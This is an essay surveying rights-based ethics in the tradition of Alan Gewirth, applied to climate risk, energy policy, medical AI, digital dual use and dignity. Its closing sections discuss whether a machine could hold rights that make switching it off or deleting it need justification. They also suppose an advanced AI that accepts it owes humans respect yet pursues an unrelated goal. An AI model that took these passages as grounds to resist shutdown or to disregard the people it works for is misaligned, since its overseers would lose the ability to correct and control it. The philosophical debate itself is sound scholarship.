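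Steigleder's test is whether a risk is trivial, sufficiently controlled, or averts a greater one. Meyer and Harald Stelzer, also from Graz, accept that people have rights but want to add up the risks to those rights across everyone affected. They set a threshold at the point where a person's basic needs are met and she can lead a minimally autonomous life. Gains and losses below the threshold count for more than those above it, though not infinitely more, and each counts in proportion to its probability.

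The figures in this example are invented. A country of 10 million people has to store toxic waste. A safe store would cost each resident €200 more than a cheap one, so the cheap store saves €2 billion. However, it has a 10% chance of leaking in a hundred years and killing all 1,000 people in a village, and no one can reduce that chance once the store is sealed. Nobody's basic well-being depends on the €200.

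An economist who values each life at €5 million calculates an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 × €5 million, or €500 million, so the cheap store comes out €1.5 billion ahead. If she also discounts future losses by 3% a year, the expected loss falls to about €26 million, which favours the cheap store even more.

Someone who protects each person's rights instead compares what each individual stands to lose. A resident could lose €200, while a villager faces a one-in-ten chance of losing her life so that others can save money they can manage without. The cheap store creates a serious risk that nobody can control, and it doesn't avert a greater one. Steigleder's criteria therefore forbid it, and would do so even if the country had 100 million inhabitants.

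Meyer and Stelzer's verdict depends on how much extra weight they give to the villagers' basic needs. With money as a rough measure of well-being, a weight above 4 rules out the cheap store, because 4 × €500 million is €2 billion. With 100 million inhabitants, the weight would have to exceed 40. For any fixed weight, enough small savings would outweigh the villagers' needs. Meyer and Stelzer accept that their view could require something like this in bizarre circumstances and do not regard it as an objection.

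Most people who believe in rights will regard it as one. But Steigleder's view also has a gap, because he doesn't say how small a risk must be to count as trivial. If the chance of a leak were one in ten billion, he would presumably allow the cheap store, and his answer changes somewhere between that and one in ten. Meyer, Schuppert and colleagues doubt that any single threshold would suit every case.

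The two sides also disagree about whether probabilities are useful here. Steigleder considers the probability estimates for climate change too unreliable for weighing harms, and wants to treat possible catastrophes simply as uncertain. Meyer and Stelzer reply that without some estimate, nobody can compare a possible future violation of a basic right with a certain violation of a lesser right today. Following the philosopher John Broome, they add that weighting harms by probability does not play down catastrophes, because a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

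Steigleder still disagrees with Meyer and Stelzer about whose rights come first. When an agent's rights conflict with the same rights of the people her action affects, Steigleder sometimes gives priority to the agent. This prevents the claims of the enormous number of future people from overriding those of people alive now. Meyer and Stelzer object that people in the distant future can never be the agents in this relationship, so the rule always favours the living. Their objection seems right, at least about harm. Nobody has to starve to feed a stranger, but it does not follow that someone may endanger a stranger's food supply to protect her own. Meyer and Stelzer's own theory sets no fixed limit on what the living may have to give up. They think the demands will be bearable in practice because basic needs take few resources to meet.

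### Cutting emissions while people are still poor

Heeger applies the ranking of rights to energy policy. He argues that the right not to suffer harm from climate change overrides less urgent rights, so there is a duty to cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero "as far and as fast as possible". By "possible" he means both technically feasible and compatible with equally urgent rights, above all those of people who are poor or have no electricity.

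This gives Heeger a way to test energy plans. A plan has to cover shipping, aviation and industry as well as electricity, and it has to count the emissions from making and scrapping equipment such as car batteries. A rich country that closes its steelworks and imports steel from a country with laxer standards has not met its duty. Heeger also doubts that wind and solar power alone can meet the world's needs. He thinks the duty to cut emissions requires assessing nuclear power impartially, though he does not endorse it.

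Broadhead and Placani are more concerned with the burden the cuts would place on poor countries. They appeal to the right to development, declared by the United Nations in 1986. Steel and cement account for 15–20% of India's emissions, and about half of the emissions from cement come from the limestone itself, so clean electricity would not eliminate them. Broadhead and Placani therefore want rich countries to develop technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air and make them available to poorer countries. Poor countries could then keep their factories running until they can replace them.

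Neither chapter discusses the other or the dispute between Steigleder and his critics in Graz, but they take different approaches to fossil fuels. Heeger warns that building gas-fired power stations as a stopgap would tie countries to fossil fuels for longer, while Broadhead and Placani would let poor countries keep using the fossil-fuel plants they already have.

Broadhead and Placani acknowledge that carbon removal has had little effect on emissions so far, that it can take up land and water, and that the prospect of it may tempt governments to delay emissions cuts. They want it used alongside other measures, not in place of them. If it fails, future people will bear the loss, while those who kept emitting will already have benefited. A poor country can justify that gamble when its people urgently need cement for houses and hospitals, but a rich country cannot justify it merely to postpone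 the expense of cutting its emissions.

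## Artificial intelligence and digital technology, 2017–2026

Düwell has written far less about AI than about climate policy. PhilArchive, an index of philosophical writing, listed 42 works under his name in early 2025, and none has AI or digital technology in its title. The index is incomplete (it omits his 2017 chapter on dignity and the regulation of technology), but the collection he co-edited for Steigleder also has no chapter on AI. Its chapters apply rights to nursing, climate change, supply chains and banks. Most applications to AI come from Brownsword, from a former Utrecht researcher, from a doctoral student in Bochum, and from computing researchers who took up Gewirth's argument directly.

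### New duties from old rights

Düwell's clearest remark on AI is a single sentence in the introduction to that collection. Düwell, Keyserlingk and Richter adopt the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's claim that an existing right can generate new duties when circumstances change. Their first example is that people began to ask what protection they owe one another against climate disasters only after scientists had studied climate change. Their second example, which they leave open, is whether patients have a right to human judgement, a question that arises only because machine learning is now widespread in healthcare.

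If a hospital starts using software to read its scans, patients have the same right to informed consent as before, but respecting that right may create a new duty for doctors to tell them that no radiologist has looked at the scans. The editors also warn against adapting opportunistically to whatever people currently demand, which presumably means that anyone who proposes a new duty must show which right it serves.

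They cite Leslye Denisse Dias Duran, who took a doctorate at the chair of applied ethics in Bochum, on human judgement. *Machine Learning in Medical Diagnosis* (2025) starts from the premise that everyone has an equal claim to the rights they need to lead their lives. To decide which rights take priority when they conflict, Dias Duran looks at the relationships between patients, clinicians, developers and institutions at each point where the software affects care, and calls the whole structure an "ecosystem of moral constellations". The framework combines a rights-based ethics of risk with relational ethics. Before adopting a program, a hospital that follows this framework has to consider whose goals the program serves and what part it should play in the clinic, as well as whether it works.

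Gewirth's ranking of rights suggests what a right to human judgement might cover. In an invented example, a program misses 2 tumours in 100 and a radiologist misses 5. If the hospital must have a radiologist read every scan instead, three more patients in every hundred with a tumour go home undiagnosed. Their health is part of basic well-being, and it is hard to name any equally necessary benefit to the other patients. A general right to a human *diagnosis* therefore looks weak. A patient may still refuse the program, since she can waive the protection it gives her, but not if the radiologist's time would come at the expense of someone else's diagnosis.

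Decisions about treatment, however, also depend on what the patient wants to do with her life. A singer with a throat tumour, for example, may have to choose between an operation that will probably cure her and a less reliable therapy that will spare her voice, and no amount of diagnostic accuracy can settle that for her. The choice is hers, but she needs someone who can depart from the usual procedure and who will answer to her if the hospital gets it wrong. A program might listen to her very well, but it cannot yet be held to account, so she has a stronger claim to have a human take responsibility for her treatment than to have a human read her scans.

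It is less clear who owes her this. Düwell and his co-editors quote Raz's observation that one can know a right exists without knowing who has the duties. They also use Shue's idea of standard threats, which are common, predictable and possible to remedy. States should protect people against these threats, but where states fail, the editors expect companies to act on forced labour among their suppliers. The editors do not extend this reasoning to software, but one could. A developer who knows that a program performs worse on patients with dark skin knows of a predictable threat and has the means to reduce it, so on this reasoning the developer should act without waiting for a regulator.

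### Digital Dual Use

Since December 2025 Düwell has belonged to a five-member project group called Digital Dual Use. It is part of ZEVEDI, a network of universities in the German state of Hesse that studies responsible digitalisation. The Darmstadt philosopher Petra Gehring leads the group, and its other members come from law and peace research.

Export law classifies goods with both civilian and military applications as "dual use" so that governments can ban their export or set conditions on it. According to ZEVEDI (2025), digital technologies cast doubt on the whole concept because people can easily copy them, connect them and use them for almost anything. All generative AI could be described as dual-use. The group is to find out whether the concept is obsolete or can be updated.

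Customs officers can stop a centrifuge at the border, but a file containing a language model can cross it in minutes. The buyer can use the model to write advertisements or to select targets for an air force. If every such model counts as dual-use, officers can no longer use the label to decide which ones to worry about.

ZEVEDI's *Digital Dual Use (DDU)* aims to develop a theoretically sound concept that people can apply in practice. The project runs for 15 months, until the end of February 2027, and the group had listed no results by April 2026. Its published aims mention neither dignity nor Gewirth, so it is not yet an application of Düwell's ethics. If Düwell brings rights into the project, Steigleder's test for risks would be an obvious tool, because the test depends partly on control and developers have very little control over a model that anyone can download.

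### Should we destroy the machines?

Brownsword had taken up machine learning much earlier, in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* (2017). In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of a remote country have destroyed their machines, including everything invented in the previous 271 years. Brownsword considers whether regulators should do something similar for the sake of human dignity. He does not think that losing to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, raises any serious question about dignity.

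Brownsword begins with what regulators must protect whatever else a society decides: an environment that can support human life, the conditions for agency (including enough trust and predictability to make plans), and the conditions for developing and acting as moral agents. Everyone needs these, regardless of their projects or moral beliefs. If a proposal for licensing machines might undermine them, Brownsword wants regulators to treat it as unreasonable, even in a democratic debate. The protection of agency echoes Gewirth, but Brownsword argues from what any community of human agents with moral aspirations has in common, which is easier to accept than Gewirth's principle.

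The third condition involves dignity. In what Brownsword calls its foundational sense, human beings express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing, which he leaves each of them to judge. A regulator who protects dignity in this sense must therefore make sure that people can still judge and choose for themselves, but does not have to take sides between liberals and conservatives.

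Brownsword examines four uses of machine learning:

- Personal digital assistants and recommender systems may make people so reliant on machines that they develop less as moral agents.
- Self-driving cars raise the same worry, and also the question whether a human being should take part in decisions about life and death.
- Autonomous weapons might indirectly weaken respect for dignity and the right to life.
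- Programs that assess the risk of crime threaten due process and individual rights. If the authorities go further and make crimes impossible, they may also remove occasions for moral choice.

Suppose a son lets his digital assistant send his mother flowers on her birthday. She gets them every year, but he no longer has to think of her. This hardly matters in a single case, but if assistants take over most of what people do for each other, some people may never learn to notice what others need. This can happen without anyone violating a right, so a regulator who looks only for victims will miss it.

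It is hard to say how much practice people need. A driver who no longer has to decide whether to slow down for a cyclist still has plenty of other chances to be considerate, and the cyclist is safer. It is also doubtful that the third condition is as neutral as Brownsword intends. Someone who cares only about results will prefer a world in which machines prevent every murder to one in which most people freely refrain from it. Brownsword replies that critics of his conditions can put their case to regulators only if those conditions are already in place. This is a good reply to someone who wants to abolish moral argument, but it does not show that people must be able to commit murder in order to argue about morality.

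He concludes that international agencies should monitor how machine learning affects the basic conditions and take precautions where necessary, while national commissions should help each society agree on the terms for using it. He would not destroy the machines or stop their development. He thinks the case for precaution is stronger where the conditions themselves are at risk than where a machine affects only some activity that depends on them.

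### Is dignity too vague for AI ethics?

The EU's data protection regulation, Digital Services Act and AI Act all refer to dignity, and the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess whether their services harm it. The old complaint that dignity has no clear content therefore matters in practice, because a lawyer writing such an assessment needs to know what would count as harm.

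Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley (2024), in *Digital Dignity*, accept much of the complaint. Both work at the University of Leicester, but Stephen Riley was previously at Utrecht, where he wrote an encyclopedia article on human dignity with Bos. They call dignity a "shibboleth", a word used to admit people to a group, with great moral force but no clear content, and trace this criticism to Arthur Schopenhauer. They also grant that dignity can stand either for justice and choice or for virtue and self-control. Liberals and communitarians disagree about which, so an appeal to dignity cannot settle their dispute.

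They reply that "dignity" can be made clear enough to be useful. They borrow the philosopher Pablo Gilabert's distinction between condition dignity, roughly a person's basic well-being, and status dignity, her standing as an equal. Lack of internet access harms a man's condition dignity if it prevents him from applying for benefits. The state harms a woman's status dignity if it uses her data without her explicit consent to decide whether she is entitled to benefits, even if it then pays her in full.

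Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley derive four groups of digital rights from this: rights against interference, such as being cut off from the internet; rights to the skills needed to use it; protection against illegitimate changes to people's rights, which might include automated decisions without human judgement; and procedural rights, such as access to a court. They concede that dignity may have little direct effect in court. They value it more as a way to examine how technology changes government and everyday life, and they want social aims to remain open to challenge in a continuing discussion of what human beings are and how they understand themselves. This approach comes close to the Utrecht project on practical self-understanding, but it is too broad to give the platform's lawyer much guidance.

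Göbel gives a stricter answer to the charge of vagueness, though she did not develop it for AI. She requires anyone who alleges an offence against dignity to name a right that someone has infringed. Brownsword's foundational sense of dignity offers a third answer. It concerns the ability to choose what is right, and leaves open what that is. The three answers can lead to different results. Suppose a widow pays for a chatbot that imitates her dead husband, knowing what it is. On Göbel's view, it is difficult to find a right that the company has infringed, unless the chatbot exploits her grief to take her money or uses letters that her children had a claim to keep private. Brownsword might ask whether she is gradually giving up the company of people who can make demands on her. Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley would ask what mourning means to human beings, and would not expect to find the answer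 in the word "dignity".

Göbel's version is the most useful to a regulator because it specifies what evidence to look for. But it then depends entirely on rights, as den Hartogh said it would, so its definition excludes the worry that something is wrong with the chatbot even if it infringes nobody's rights.

Utrecht's largest recent effort in this field is its part in a ten-year Dutch research programme on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies, led by the University of Twente. The programme began in 2020, the year Düwell gave up his Utrecht chair. Its researchers study how technology unsettles the concepts that people use to make moral judgements. A standard example is the mechanical ventilator, which kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had stopped working and so led doctors to reconsider what death is. Gewirth instead fixes the concept of an agent at the start and derives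 the rest of his theory from it. If a machine seems to act, a researcher in the Dutch programme can ask whether people should change their concept of agency, whereas a follower of Gewirth has to ask whether the machine fits the existing concept.

### Gewirth's argument and advanced AI

In 2014 the computational linguist András Kornai proposed using Gewirth's argument to limit what advanced AI would do. Gewirth addressed his argument to every agent and did not mention human biology, so Kornai reasoned that it would also cover a machine at least as autonomous and rational as a human being. If the argument is sound, such a machine would have to accept that human beings have rights to freedom and well-being, or contradict itself. The proposal is appealing because greater intelligence would not free the machine from this commitment, but only help it see the contradiction sooner.

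A proposal like this requires a very reliable argument. In 2018 the logicians David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller translated Gewirth's reasoning, as Beyleveld reconstructs it, into a language that the proof checker Isabelle/HOL can process. Besides ordinary logic, they needed a logic of conditional obligations, for rules such as "if you have broken it, you ought to pay for it", and a logic for the word "I", which refers to whichever agent is going through the argument. The computer confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises they had written down. They also used it to check that the premises are consistent, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

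One of their premises leads from what the agent regards as a necessary good to what ought to be the case, and Gewirth's critics reject this step. The formalisation makes the dispute more precise, because critics can point to the line they reject, but it gives them no new reason to accept it.

Kornai's proposal has a further problem even if every premise is true. A machine could flout the principle, as Beyleveld concedes people can. It might be able to prove that it owes human beings respect and still pursue an unrelated goal. Engineers would have to build it to act on such conclusions, which is much of what they hoped the argument would achieve.

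### Could a machine hold rights?

If a machine must respect human beings because it is an agent, human beings must respect its freedom and well-being for the same reason. Its owner would then need a justification for switching it off, and a company that relied on Gewirth's argument to restrain its machine could not consistently treat the machine as mere property.

The editors Düwell, Keyserlingk and Richter write that it makes sense to demand respect for rights only among embodied, vulnerable human beings. Angels, in their example, might have duties or be perfectly virtuous, but it is difficult to think of them as having rights, because they need nothing and nobody can hurt them. The editors do not mention machines, either here or where they list embryos, brain-dead patients and animals as disputed cases.

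Gewirth's argument cannot support the hope that an advanced machine would be like an angel, with duties to human beings and no claims against them. In his argument, an agent derives her duties to others from rights she first claims for herself. An angel who needs nothing would not claim those rights, so she would have none to extend to others. Her duties would have to come from another theory, perhaps Kant's.

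Unlike angels, actual machines need electricity and run on hardware that can break, and people can delete them. But such dependence matters for rights only if the machine has purposes of its own. A thermostat also needs electricity, yet nobody wrongs it by unplugging it. The editors' remark about vulnerability therefore still leaves open whether a machine is an agent. If they meant "human" to exclude machines by definition, they would need a reason that Gewirth does not supply.

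An AI system told to repair a fault in a payroll program decides which files to open, tries a repair, finds that it fails and tries another. It certainly chooses means, but it may not have chosen the purpose, which came from the user. A human programmer also gets her tasks from somebody else, but she took the job for her own reasons and could leave it. An agent in Gewirth's sense, even a burglar, thinks her purpose worth achieving by some standard of her own. The system's behaviour does not show whether it has such a standard. Nor would its claiming to have one, because it learned to talk from people who have such standards. Brownsword leaves open whether machines could ever become conscious and have intentions.

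Beyleveld has dealt with a similar uncertainty in bioethics. He argues that when we cannot know whether a being is an agent, we should give it more protection the more likely it is to be one. He developed this argument for beings such as embryos and animals, but it would also apply to machines. A machine with a small chance of being an agent would have a weak claim to protection. Human needs would override that claim in nearly any conflict, but it might still count against destroying the machine for amusement.

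The machine's rights would also differ in content from a human being's. Gewirth's ranking depends on an agent's needs, and a machine needs neither food nor sleep. Its owner could switch it off for a year and restart it with its memory and abilities intact, whereas a human being would not survive such an interruption. Pausing the machine would therefore be much less serious than deleting it, and deleting it would be less serious if there were a backup.
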